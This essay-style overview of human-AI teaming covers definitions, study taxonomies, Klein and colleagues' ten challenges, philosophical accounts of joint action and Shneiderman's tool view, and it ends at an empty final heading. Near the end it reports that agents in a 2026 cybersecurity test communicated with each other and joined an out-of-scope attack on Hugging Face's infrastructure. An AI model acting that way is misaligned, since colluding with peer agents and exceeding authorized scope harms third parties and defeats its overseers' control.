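# Human-AI teaming: can AI systems be genuine members of a team with people?

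## What counts as a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently toward a common goal. Some researchers call much the same thing a human-machine, human-agent or human-autonomy team. Engineers were already writing about AI teammates for human operators by 1995. According to *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (2023), the US government's 2023 plan for AI research called for more work on human-AI teaming because research on how AI systems perform alone generally neglects what they must do in a team.

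Some skeptics of human-AI teaming think an AI system cannot belong to a team, some think people should not treat it as though it did, and some point out that people and AI together often do no better than one of them alone. Much of the argument depends on what "team" means, and researchers use the word for very different things.

### One robot, three descriptions

After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people from military and law enforcement agencies searched the site with trained dogs and drones. Someone had to process the drones' output by hand after each flight. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the National Academies treats the operation as a fair model for human-AI teaming because very different actors had to coordinate their work. Suppose the crew also had a ground robot that could crawl into gaps in the rubble.

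A firefighter might steer a robot with a joystick and watch its camera feed. The robot is a tool in this case. It extends her reach, as a pole with a flashlight on the end would, and it stops when she puts the controller down.

She might instead mark a sector on a map and let the robot plan its own route, avoid obstacles and log heat signatures. The robot is then a supervised machine. She watches the screen, corrects bad readings and stops the robot when it heads for an unstable slab.

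Describing the robot as a teammate requires more communication in both directions. Suppose the robot finds a gap too narrow to enter, sends the location to the people shoring up that side, and moves to the next sector so that nobody has to wait. A medic redirects it toward a voice she has heard. It signals that its battery will not last the detour, and the crew sends a person. The robot and the crew now each do part of a job that neither can finish alone, and either can start an exchange.

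The hardware could be identical in all three cases. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) make a similar point with aircraft in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. A pilot trusts her life to an autopilot and thinks of it as part of the controls, like the buttons in an elevator. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of her trusted wingman, though her safety depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. With a drone wingman, she has to give up control and believe that it will back her up. Lyons and colleagues think the difference is real and attribute much of it to the human, who brings to the wingman the social habits people evolved for hunting and fighting in groups.

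### Definitions, and what researchers can measure

Psychologists who study teams mostly agree on what a human team is. Eduardo Salas and his colleagues define a team as two or more individuals with a common goal, assigned roles and interdependence, meaning that one member's results depend on what another does. They add that membership usually lasts for a limited time.

The main criterion for a team is interdependence. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee does not count these as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding. By the same test, several soldiers who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. The committee does not require a team member to be human, or to work the way a human does. A dog searches rubble using different cues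 from a firefighter's and is still part of the response.

The most complete definition of human-AI teaming comes from Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. They reviewed recent literature, found that most papers treated the term as self-explanatory, and built a definition from theories of human teams and elements found across the papers. They define human-AI teaming as a process in which people and at least partly autonomous AI systems, with unique and complementary capabilities, work interdependently as team members toward a common goal. Roles adapt during the process, which requires coordination and communication in both directions. Members must also share their intents, their awareness of the situation and their mental models (their working pictures of the task and of each other), and there must be trust.

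Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote this definition and doubt that anyone could use it to identify a team. It is unclear how a researcher would distinguish "acting as a team member" from being a good tool, what it means to share a goal with an AI, or whether that goal belongs to the task or to the whole team. Some of the other elements are easier to study. An experimenter can judge interdependence from the design of a task, and can also log messages, time handovers and ask people how much they trust the system. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) counts 76 studies in an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues. According to Berretta and colleagues, the review found 70 studies that looked at performance, 24 at trust, 23 at situation awareness, 15 at team coordination and six at shared mental models. Researchers had therefore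 studied performance, which any tool can improve, far more often than the shared understanding that is supposed to distinguish a team.

The supervised robot belongs to an older tradition. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and, in a 1976 formulation by Sheridan and Johannsen, stands ready "to diagnose difficulties and intervene in the case of abnormality or undesirable outcomes". Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank added a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which one person monitored four target-spotting agents, illustrates the middle of the scale. At level 4 the agents suggested whether an object was friendly, neutral or hostile and the person decided; at level 5 they marked it and the person confirmed or changed the mark; at level 7 the mark stood unless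 the person stepped in. At the top level, according to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, the computer selects and carries out the task and decides whether to inform the human at all. The scale ranks how much a machine does without permission, not whether it works as part of a team. A robot that swept the whole Surfside site without contacting anybody would rank very high but would not be a teammate. Supervision also has well-known failures, and many arguments for teaming start from them.

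### Five kinds of team under one name

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for the phrase "human-AI team" in work dated before April 2025 to learn what experimenters had been studying. The search returned 552 records. At one stage of screening, they discarded 111 papers that used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement further. They ended with 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies.

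Hughes then coded each study with a taxonomy that psychologists had built for all-human teams. It has six team-level characteristics, and two of them, physical distance and lifespan, fitted AI so awkwardly that the pair left them out of the sorting. Studies with the same labels on the remaining four went into the same type:

- Interdependence is sequential when one member acts and then the other, reciprocal when two members go back and forth, and intensive when everyone works jointly at once. (It can also be pooled, with members contributing separately, but no study had this.)
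- Roles are functional when members cannot swap jobs and divisional when they can.
- Leadership may sit with one designated member, rotate, or be distributed among several at the same time. An outside manager can also lead, though none did here.
- Communication runs up and down a chain, through a central member, or freely among all, which the taxonomy calls a star.

| Type | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership and communication | Studies | Example |
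|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant (one person, one AI) | Sequential | Functional | Designated, chain | 18 | AI proposes a label for a photograph; the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency (three or more members) | Intensive | Functional | Distributed, star | 11 | AI navigator, human pilot and human photographer fly reconnaissance |
| Ad hoc forced dependency (one person, one AI) | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated, chain | 6 | Person and AI fill food orders in a video game, each able to do only some of the cooking |
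| Paired equanimity (one person, one AI) | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed, star | 4 | Person and AI play on the same side in a car-football video game |
| Group equanimity (three or more members) | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed, star | 3 | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The five types cover 42 of the 54 studies; the other 12 had rarer combinations. The largest type, the AI assistant, is also the hardest to call a team, because the person could do the whole task alone and makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli admit that they find it difficult to say how the AI in these studies is more than a tool. They calculate that requiring the AI to be more than a tool and to bring capabilities the human lacks would exclude 25 studies (46% of the total), made up of all the assistant studies and the two types with interchangeable roles.

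A finding about one of these types may not apply to another. An experiment on how a person and an AI share the lead in a video game is of little use to someone designing software that suggests a diagnosis, because the lead never shifts in that kind of team. The number of members isn't enough to identify the type, since three of the five types pair one person with one AI. The field isn't enough either. By Hughes and Habli's coding, the five disaster-response papers in the set fall under three different types, with one more outside all five types. In that last paper, the robot clears rubble and enters buildings, the person treats victims and changes the robot's battery, and both carry people out. This is about as close as the literature gets to the imagined Surfside robot.

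The exact counts are uncertain because one person did the coding, and this sort of judgment is hard to make consistently. In a separate audit of 86 papers, *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coders classify the human arrangement in some of the same papers. One pair agreed on 9 of 16 and another on 7 of 15. The search behind the counts also missed papers with "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" in the title, which include much of the military work. The main finding still holds because it requires only that the studies differ a great deal.

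Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the human side. The papers they audited include a study of endoscopists who reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support, and another of physicians and nurses who worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive-care teams. Both count as human-AI teaming, but only the intensive-care study contains clinicians coordinating with each other, so a review that pools the two and concludes that AI improves clinical teamwork goes beyond its evidence. Readers cannot rely on vocabulary to tell the two kinds of study apart, since 14 of the 27 papers about one person and one AI described their results in team terms, as did 20 of the 23 about groups of people. (Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so these proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.) Abstracts do not help much either. Of 74 papers that looked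 like direct evidence about human-AI teaming at screening, 36 turned out not to be when read in full.

### Three claims that often run together

With the word this loose, three separate objections to it tend to blur into one.

One objection is that AI cannot be a teammate. It compares what AI systems can do with what joint work requires, and it depends heavily on how a team is defined. If a pilot and photographer cannot fly their mission without an AI navigator, the navigator plausibly has a role and is interdependent with them. It is much less certain that it shares their intents and mental models. The National Academies committee strongly favors describing people and AI systems as teams, but it judged that the AI systems of its day fell "substantially short" of the criteria for an effective teammate. A system that met those criteria would refute the objection.

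The claim that people should not treat AI as a teammate rests on how the word affects designers and users, so more capable AI would not refute it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asks whether users who expect a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He would rather designers thought of AI as supertools or active appliances, which keep the human plainly in charge. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* describes a related worry, that the teaming idea will lead to humans losing control of AI systems. More capable AI could make both concerns worse. The committee replies that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equals in authority or responsibility. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) go much further in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, writing that AI should be viewed as a genuine teammate and no longer as a tool.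 This is also a recommendation, and measuring what AI can do will not settle it alone.

The claim that human-AI teams do not perform better can be tested empirically once the comparison is specified. Outperforming the unaided person is a much lower standard than outperforming whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The committee notes that people commonly assume the team will outperform both. It judges that this will happen only if the humans can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review of healthcare studies in which AI often improved clinicians' performance, but strong complementarity, where the team outperforms both the clinician and the AI alone, was rare.

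A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. An endoscopist and good lesion-detection software might do better together than either would alone, without forming a team. A rescue crew with a robot might meet every definition above and still find fewer survivors than the robot would alone.

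## The case that AI systems cannot meet the requirements of teamwork

The objection that AI cannot be a teammate usually starts from what the members of a good human team do for one another. One of the most widely read accounts of this kind is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich (2004). They wrote for engineers who wanted to build better software agents and robots, and offered their list of challenges partly as a blueprint, so their doubts can't be attributed to hostility towards having machines on teams.

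### Four requirements of joint activity

Klein and colleagues define joint activity as an extended set of actions by several people who coordinate with one another. The parties must enter into a Basic Compact, be predictable to each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues then list ten challenges without grouping them. Sorting these under the four requirements simplifies a little, since several fit under more than one.

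The Basic Compact is an agreement, often tacit, to work together and keep the coordination from breaking down. The parties don't all need to want the same thing. Runners in a relay share a goal, while drivers on a highway each want to get home safely, but the drivers are also in a compact because each gives up some short-term advantage for the sake of the whole. The central duty in the compact is that anyone who drops out has to signal it. For example, a driver who is rushing someone to the hospital may have good reason to break the rules of the road, and she turns on her emergency blinkers so that other drivers know she has become less predictable. People also have to keep renewing the agreement. In a conversation they take turns, show interest and clear up misunderstandings, and when one person stops doing so, the other begins to suspect that this person is no longer really taking part.

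Three of the challenges are relevant here. An agent must accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it is unable or unwilling to do its part (challenge 1). It must be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes (challenge 7). The planning software of the time could not do this, because it took a set of goals and returned a supposedly complete plan. An agent must also help limit the effort that coordination takes (challenge 10). The imagined robot at Surfside met a small part of the first challenge when it signaled that its battery would not last the detour.

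Predictability matters because people plan their own actions around what they expect others to do. Skilled teams get it from long experience together, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on written procedures instead. An agent must therefore be predictable and able to predict others (challenge 3), have an adequate model of what its partners intend and whether they are in trouble (challenge 2), and make its own status and intentions obvious (challenge 5). Klein and colleagues illustrate these challenges with the flight management system of a commercial jet, which sometimes left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. They warn that people can often guess how a colleague is thinking by consulting their own thoughts, but that this usually fails with machines.

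Directability is team members' ability to change each other's actions as conditions and priorities change. Agents must be directable (challenge 4), and planning technology must be collaborative from the start, with every plan open to revision (challenge 8). One method Klein and colleagues favor is to govern an agent through policies, explicit limits on its behavior that people can change while it runs, without rewriting its code. If the agent performs badly, its supervisors tighten the limits at once. For collaborative planning, they point to software by James Allen and George Ferguson that tracked an overall plan, checked for failures that were becoming likely, and reassigned work when failures occurred.

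Common ground is the knowledge and beliefs that the parties share, and someone has to keep checking that they still share them. Klein and colleagues observed an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned to make sure.

The remaining two challenges concern this kind of work. An agent must read its partners' signals, including pauses and changes of pace (challenge 6), and help manage attention (challenge 9). For example, ice on a wing can make the lift on the two sides of an aircraft unequal, and the automation compensates without alerting the crew. The pilots may notice nothing until the system nears the limit of what it can correct. Then they have to take over, late or unprepared, when the aircraft is already hard to handle.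 The usual engineering answer is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to trip either so early that it becomes a nuisance or too late to help. A good copilot would mention at a sensible moment that the controls felt heavy.

### Adaptability and the cost of coordination

Most of these failures seem avoidable with a more capable machine, but greater capability can make two of the challenges worse.

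A more adaptable agent may be less predictable. Suppose the Surfside robot learns over several days which gaps tend to hold survivors and changes the order of its search. It may find people faster, but a crew that learned the old order will send its shoring team to the wrong side. Klein and colleagues add that when a system keeps adapting to its operators, the operators may become reluctant to adapt to it, since their adjustments could be out of date by the next shift. They observe that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms but hesitate to trust complex agents as much.

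The other challenge is to limit the effort of coordination, because every signal, check and explanation takes time and energy. A robot that asked for confirmation before each turn would be predictable and directable, but the crew would soon stop using it. Even between people, coordination can take a lot of effort. The brigade commander, for example, had to do an aide's job to be sure that one officer had seen one change on a screen. Klein and colleagues think that team members tacitly expect each other to keep this effort low, and that agents should fit operators' needs instead of making operators fit theirs. A machine could meet the other nine challenges and still fail this one if working with it took more effort than it saved.

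Klein and colleagues concluded that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people use. Software agents had cooperated with each other with limited success, using an explicit formal model of shared intentions that helped them recover when something went wrong. But this worked only within the narrow range of things the agents could communicate and reason about, and adding people created new problems. Klein and colleagues also cite Charles Billings and Woods for the view that human-machine teams will always be hard to design because people and machines are inherently unequal in their skill at coordinating. That is a stronger claim than one about current and foreseeable automation, and the ten challenges alone do not support it.

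They also conceded that some future agents might enter a restricted compact and join a team as a young child or a novice can. Such agents would be members, though of a low grade, because they would take language too literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance, and their partners would have to allow for this.

### Mental models, a sense of self, and trust

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots may prove untrustworthy because they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams will reject them. They proposed benchmarks for evaluating human-robot teams and guidelines for other ways of organizing groups of people and robots.

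A year later, Groom's *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* set out the reasoning at more length. She used research on human teams to list what successful teammates do: they share a goal and mental models, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on each other as a good thing, know and fulfill their roles, and trust each other. She treated conversation as the basis for all of these. Without it, a firefighter cannot find out whether the robot beside her is pursuing the same goal, so she has no grounds for trusting it in danger.

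Groom draws on the cybernetician Gordon Pask's account of conversation, in which each party builds its own meaning, infers what the other means, and compares the two. To do that with people, a robot needs some grasp of human goals and motives and of the actions they lead to. A rescuer in a collapsed building is trying to survive, protect her colleagues and finish the search all at once, while a robot has a few simple goals that somebody set for it. Groom imagines a robot that stays in a burning void and destroys itself, despite having a goal of avoiding danger, and whose human teammates feel frustrated and betrayed. A person who had let the team down could acknowledge it and try to repair the relationship, but a robot that cannot hold a conversation has no way to do so.

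Evidence in Groom's own paper complicates the prediction that people will reject such robots. She cites a study of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in which half of the families developed social relationships with the machine, naming it and talking to it. She also reports anecdotes of soldiers who named the robots they worked with and grieved when one was badly damaged. A Roomba has no mental model of the family, so people plainly can grow attached to a machine that has no mind and doesn't even appear to converse. But Groom and Nass's argument is about reliance, and growing attached to a machine takes much less than relying on one in a fire.

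There is also a position between full membership and rejection. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* cites Groom and Nass's observation that some team members may have the privileges of a human member while others are limited to tasks with less responsibility. These limited members resemble the novice that Klein and colleagues describe.

Mark Stefik, a computer scientist, reviewed the same subject in a 2023 position paper and concluded that robust AIs that collaborate like talented people "remain out of reach". He took the ten challenges as a description of what competent adults do, but illustrated one with a toddler called Macer. Macer is building a tower of blocks when he sees his father standing at a closet with an armful of presents. He gets up, turns the knob and holds the door open. To do this, Macer has to know what his father wants, that his father needs both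 arms for the packages, and what will happen if he lets go of one. Macer could help without anyone building him a model of the task, whereas developers of AI systems, Stefik noted, had to build one for every new application.

Stefik is skeptical only of existing systems. He wanted a radical change in method that would produce AIs able to learn, share what they learn and collaborate. His standard, collaborating like talented people, is also very high. Many people fall short of it and remain on their teams, so falling short does not show that an AI isn't a teammate.

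### Which requirements need a humanlike mind

The requirements that Klein and colleagues describe are mostly behaviors, which engineering can improve. Groom and Nass say a teammate must also have certain attributes, such as a sense of self, and nobody knows how to give a machine one. Their objection would therefore still apply to AI systems that behaved much better than current ones.

In a 2023 forum discussion, human factors researchers debated whether AI systems can be teammates. McCarthy (2023) opened the discussion in *Tools or Teammates?* by describing two camps. One holds that AI systems lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness, and the other replies that search dogs also lack human cognitive abilities. Nancy Cooke, a researcher on team cognition, answered McCarthy that people might do better to think of machine teammates as members of another species. That comparison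 also supports the skeptics, since according to *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025), physical and cognitive differences between humans and their nonhuman teammates limit which tasks the nonhuman members can do and how far they understand the team's larger goals.

The example of the dog shows that a team member doesn't need a human mind, but it leaves open whether a member needs a mind of some kind. Groom and Nass could reply that a dog has wants and fears that its handler can learn to read. Testing that reply means asking, for each requirement of teamwork, what would be missing if a machine had only the right behavior.

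Directability would lose nothing, since even a steering wheel is directable. Mutual directability also requires that the machine be able to redirect people, but the Surfside robot does that when it sends the location of a gap to the shoring team.

Predictability in a team involves both being predictable and predicting others. Having a mind may even make it harder to be predictable, given how easily people trust simple deterministic mechanisms. Predicting others does require a model of them, but Klein and colleagues' account doesn't require that model to work as a human's does, as long as its predictions are good enough to act on.

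Common ground is more demanding because the agent has to track who knows what, notice when that record is out of date, and correct it. An observer can still check whether it does this. If a medic changes the plan while the robot is out of radio contact, the robot either asks what it missed when it returns or carries on with the old plan.

Whether a machine can meet the remaining requirement, the Basic Compact, depends on how one reads it. Highway drivers rely on each other's lane-keeping and signals without checking whether the other drivers are sincere, and a machine that reliably behaved the same way would give its partners everything they use. But Klein and colleagues also say that an agent must understand and accept the joint goals. If accepting a goal means taking on an obligation to other people, good conduct may not be enough, and some philosophers of shared intention would say for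 that reason that a machine cannot enter the compact. Michael Rayo, an engineer who replied to McCarthy, noted that some of his colleagues mark this difference by saying that a machine can be a "team player" but not a "teammate".

Groom allows that robots might successfully fake mental models, provided that some system inside them serves a similar purpose and people can take it for a mental model. This concedes more than her conclusion suggests, because it requires only behavior that stays convincing, above all when something goes wrong, rather than a humanlike mind. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, another participant in the 2023 discussion, doubted that any agent could meet this requirement. She said that no AI agent then in existence could stay convincingly humanlike through long use in the real world without deception, and that the illusion breaks as soon as the agent does something mindless.

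People might not need the illusion, because they can work with an unfamiliar kind of mind when they know how it differs from their own. Stephen Gilbert, in the same discussion, gave the example of an uncle who, since a stroke, understands everything but sometimes cannot find the word he wants. A stranger who has been told this will wait for him to finish. On this view, a humanlike mind matters mainly because it saves the partner effort, since she can use herself as a guide and doesn't have to learn how the other mind works. The issue is then how much effort coordination takes, which is Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge.

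The whole argument assumes that requirements taken from human teams also apply to mixed ones. Hughes and Habli write that researchers have yet to determine which aspects of teaming carry over from people to human-AI teams and which are unique to them. A skeptic therefore has to show both that AI systems fail to meet a requirement and that a human-AI team goes wrong as a result. The wing-icing case does this for attention management, since the crew takes over the aircraft too late. Groom and Nass offer no equally concrete case for a sense of self.

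### What language models have changed

Groom wrote that no robot had come close to fully engaging in conversation. Large language models have made that premise very hard to defend, at least for software. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the software agents research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) say that these models have expanded agents' ability to interpret instructions, give explanations and act through other software. Stefik's complaint about Macer's closet is also weaker now. Giving a system structured knowledge of its task used to take a lot of engineering, but Mirsky and colleagues think language models can now propose much of that knowledge, though someone still has to validate it.

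Stefik's paper imagines an exchange between an analyst and an AI. The analyst supposes that a ship arrived late because its engine ran slowly. The AI suggests headwinds or debris, finds neither in the records, and then notices from satellite images of the wake that the ship left its course and stopped for half an hour. In 2023 the exchange illustrated an ability that AI systems lacked, but a language model with access to the right data could plausibly take the AI's part today.

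Language models can now hold the kind of conversation that Groom considered the foundation of teamwork, but the other requirements do not automatically follow. A sensible conversation between people is good evidence that they understand the task in the same way. It is weaker evidence when one party is a language model. Fluent interaction alone does not establish shared understanding, as Mirsky and colleagues put it, and an agent may give a plausible account of what a person intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new facts arrive. Language models have succeeded on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, but the results still depend on how the tester formulates the task.

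The challenge of revealing intentions has changed in much the same way. An agent can state its plan in clear English, which a flight management system could not. But the written reasoning that a model produces can omit factors that influenced its answer. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, warns in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that explanations may not reflect the process behind them. A wrong explanation may be worse for a team than no explanation, because the crew at least knows when it hasn't been given one.

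Predictability has improved least. Etzioni observes that a model may answer a question superbly and then make egregious errors when someone rewords it slightly. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, call this jagged intelligence, meaning superhuman performance on some tasks and brittle, often opaque failures on others. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), people who had an agent in their team's chat struggled to decide how far to trust it because they had no clear idea of how it operated, and one called it a "black box". Klein and colleagues anticipated this problem two decades earlier in their warning about adaptable agents.

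The skeptics of 2025 and 2026 tend to make a more modest case than Groom and Nass did. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) describes the ten challenges as an early statement of what a machine must do to take part in joint activity, and says that people apply team expectations to AI even where they fit imperfectly. Kartik Talamadupula, who works on software for mixed workforces of people and AI, endorses teaming but told Communications of the ACM that it is still far off, because language models lack the depth of a real expert and people cannot fully trust them.

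Mirsky and colleagues come nearest to restating Klein and colleagues' argument for current systems. In their example, a personal assistant organizing someone's busy week may move a routine appointment without asking, but should not cancel an important meeting. It has to ask often enough to avoid overstepping, but not so often that it becomes useless. Linking agents and tools through shared protocols does not settle who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change when one of them cannot deliver. These requirements amount to the Basic Compact, but unlike Groom and Nass, Mirsky and colleagues regard meeting them as an engineering problem. They want the system to keep an explicit record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments, so that a failure leads to renewed coordination and not just another attempt by the model.

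Talamadupula's worry about depth now looks like the weaker half of his complaint. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks, and scored each model only on the tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. One model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 238 of them alone. When every teammate behaved well, the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded about 96 to 98% of the time. When a teammate caused a problem, their scores fell by 20 to 32 points. They almost always refused unsafe shortcuts, but they passed only 45% of the tests in which a colleague who held a key fact became upset and withdrew. When a teammate pressed for a selfish split, they reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. Dealing with the upset colleague resembles Klein and colleagues' challenge of reading signals,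 and dealing with the selfish one resembles their challenge of negotiating goals. The troublesome teammates followed scripts and the other partners were AI models, so the results do not show how the same systems would fare with people, but they do suggest that ability at the task is no longer what holds these systems back.

Wu and colleagues also mention an incident that neither Klein nor Groom foresaw. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had recognized that the attack was out of scope. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The agents cooperated readily but with the wrong party, whereas the older worry was that machines would be unable to cooperate. A Basic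 Compact requires an agent both to help its partners and to keep to the goals of the joint enterprise, and these agents helped their partners but abandoned those goals.

Klein and colleagues' concession about the child and the novice also needs reconsidering. They expected a limited machine teammate to be literal-minded about language and poor at its work, and people know how to supervise someone like that. Language models are nearly the opposite. They handle language easily and outperform people at some difficult tasks, then fail at others without warning. Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that expectations carried over from human teamwork systematically misdescribe such systems. A crew chief who takes on a novice has a fair idea of which jobs to hold back. With a system that writes an excellent situation report and then misreads a simple order, she would have to find that out job by job,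 which adds to the work of coordination.

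## The case that AI systems should not be treated as teammates

A more capable AI system could overcome most of the failures described so far, but some critics would still object to calling it a teammate. Some are philosophers who argue that teammates have obligations to each other, and that a product can't owe or be owed anything. Others argue that calling AI a teammate makes people worse at their own part of the work, which researchers have begun to test since 2025.

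### What people who act together owe each other

Philosophers of joint action usually start from small examples, such as two people painting a house or going for a walk. They ask how doing these things together differs from merely happening to paint the same house or walk side by side.

Michael Bratman, in work from the early 1990s onward, explains shared intention in terms of the intentions of individuals. Suppose two analysts are writing a report on flood defenses. On Bratman's account, they share an intention to write it if each intends that the two of them write it, each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their intentions interlock because each refers to the other. Their plans need not agree in every detail. One analyst may want ten pages and the other forty, but both must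 be willing to settle the matter, and neither may impose her choice by locking the other out of the file.

Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves something out. In "Walking Together" (1990), she observes that if two people are out for a walk together and one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to call him back, but would not be entitled to call back a stranger who happened to be walking at the same pace. Gilbert explains the difference by joint commitment. Both walkers have openly shown that they are ready to commit to the walk together, and afterwards neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each owes it to the other to play a part. An analyst who abandons the report without telling her coauthor has therefore wronged him, even if he can easily finish it.

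If an AI system replaced one of the analysts, it might still meet Bratman's conditions, demanding as they are, because he understands an intention largely through its role in planning. An intention persists, rules out incompatible options and prompts a search for ways to carry it out. A system that kept to a plan for the report over several weeks, fitted its sections to the remaining analyst's and helped when she got stuck would have something that plays much of this role. People could dispute whether it really intends that *they* write the report, but they would at least be disputing how the system works.

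Gilbert's account is much harder for an AI system to satisfy. If the analyst loses interest and deletes the draft, she has not let the system down, and she doesn't need its permission to stop. If the system stops halfway, she can complain to the company that sells it, because the company has a contract with her. The system itself owes her nothing, and planning or writing better would not change that. It could be a party to a joint commitment only if people could have obligations to it and hold it to obligations of its own, which is a question about its moral standing.

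Much therefore depends on whether obligation is part of acting together or only usually accompanies it. Bratman takes the second view, as in effect do philosophers who defend asymmetric accounts of joint action, which require less of one party than of the other. Someone who sides with Gilbert can accept every improvement in AI and still say that the analyst wrote the report alone, using a remarkable tool.

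### Peers and products

Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* from the meaning of the word "collaboration". They think it presumes parties who are, or at least behave as if they were, of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. Current AI systems do not qualify, and Robbins and colleagues want a sharp line between real peers and "faux" ones.

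They describe a machine in a relationship of heteronomy to one or more people, rather than two autonomous agents. Heteronomy means that somebody else sets the machine's ends, though it may have a lot of freedom over means. The AI system writing about flood defenses can choose its sources and the order of its sections, but a person decided that there would be a report. That person may not be the one working with the system, and may want different things. Robbins and colleagues expect employers to own and operate most people's AI "co-workers", so they regard workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital, not labor. Suppose the analyst's employer has set the system to record how much of each section she wrote herself. If she thinks of the system as a colleague, she may tell it that she is falling behind, but she would be more careful if she thought of it as her employer's software.

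Similar status seems too strong a requirement for team membership. A search dog has no moral responsibility, somebody owns it, and its handler chooses the goal, yet the National Academies committee counts it as part of the rescue team. Robbins and colleagues could reply that the dog is not a collaborator either. A better reply, based on transparency, is that nobody mistakes a dog for a peer and no company can change its loyalties overnight with a software update. This part of their case doesn't need a theory of joint action, but it depends on who owns the system, so it would be weaker against an AI that the analyst ran on her own computer for her own purposes.

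### Powerful tools under human control

Ben Shneiderman's complaint is mainly about design. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he describes what he calls Nass's fallacy. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had shown, in experiments beginning in the 1990s, that people respond socially to computers. Designers then inferred that they should build computers that invite such responses, without checking whether a less humanlike design would work better.

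Shneiderman's example is a rescue robot whose design team had software interpret its video and send the operators text messages describing what the robot was "seeing". A photograph would have given the operators more detail, and sooner. The team had copied the way a human scout reports over a radio, and so gave up something that machines do better than scouts. He thinks the teammate metaphor regularly leads designers to emulate human abilities and neglect what computers have and people lack, such as huge databases, superhuman sensors and displays dense with information.

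He also distinguishes people from computers by responsibility and creativity. Better systems could refute his claim that computers do not readily match human creativity, because it is about capability. His claim that computers are never liable or accountable is instead about law and morality. He notes that the US Air Force replaced a name for its drones that suggested autonomy with "remotely piloted vehicles", to make clear who was responsible for them.

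Shneiderman rejects the objection that treating AI systems as tools gives up the benefits of autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, every step towards automation reduces human control, and Shneiderman once thought in similar terms. *Human-Centered AI*, his slides for a 2021 workshop, contrasts the advice to designers in the 1986 edition of his textbook, to balance automation against control, with the advice in the 2016 edition, to ensure control while increasing automation. The slides plot automation and control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both.

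Shneiderman wrote in a 2021 essay that digital cameras contain a great deal of AI, but users still get the picture they want. The da Vinci surgical robot automates fine movement while a surgeon guides the instruments from a console. NASA's Mars rovers detect and avoid obstacles by themselves, while dozens of operators on Earth control their systems. Shneiderman calls the robot and the rovers, which are operated remotely, tele-bots. He argues that people can control all of these devices because they can see the possible actions, choose among them and anticipate the result.

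The examples show that high automation and high control are compatible, but the kind of control varies. The surgeon directs each movement, while the rover's operators are too far away to do that and have to leave some decisions to the machine. An AI agent that works for hours between checks is more like the rover, except that it may have one busy supervisor instead of a control room. Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high control is then possible only if the supervisor really does check. His preference for visual controls over conversation also dates from before chatbots were in common use, and it would be hard to maintain now that typing a request is often the quickest way to direct a powerful system. Although none of this makes the system a peer, some of what he disliked about humanlike interfaces turned out to be useful.

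### Effort and commitment

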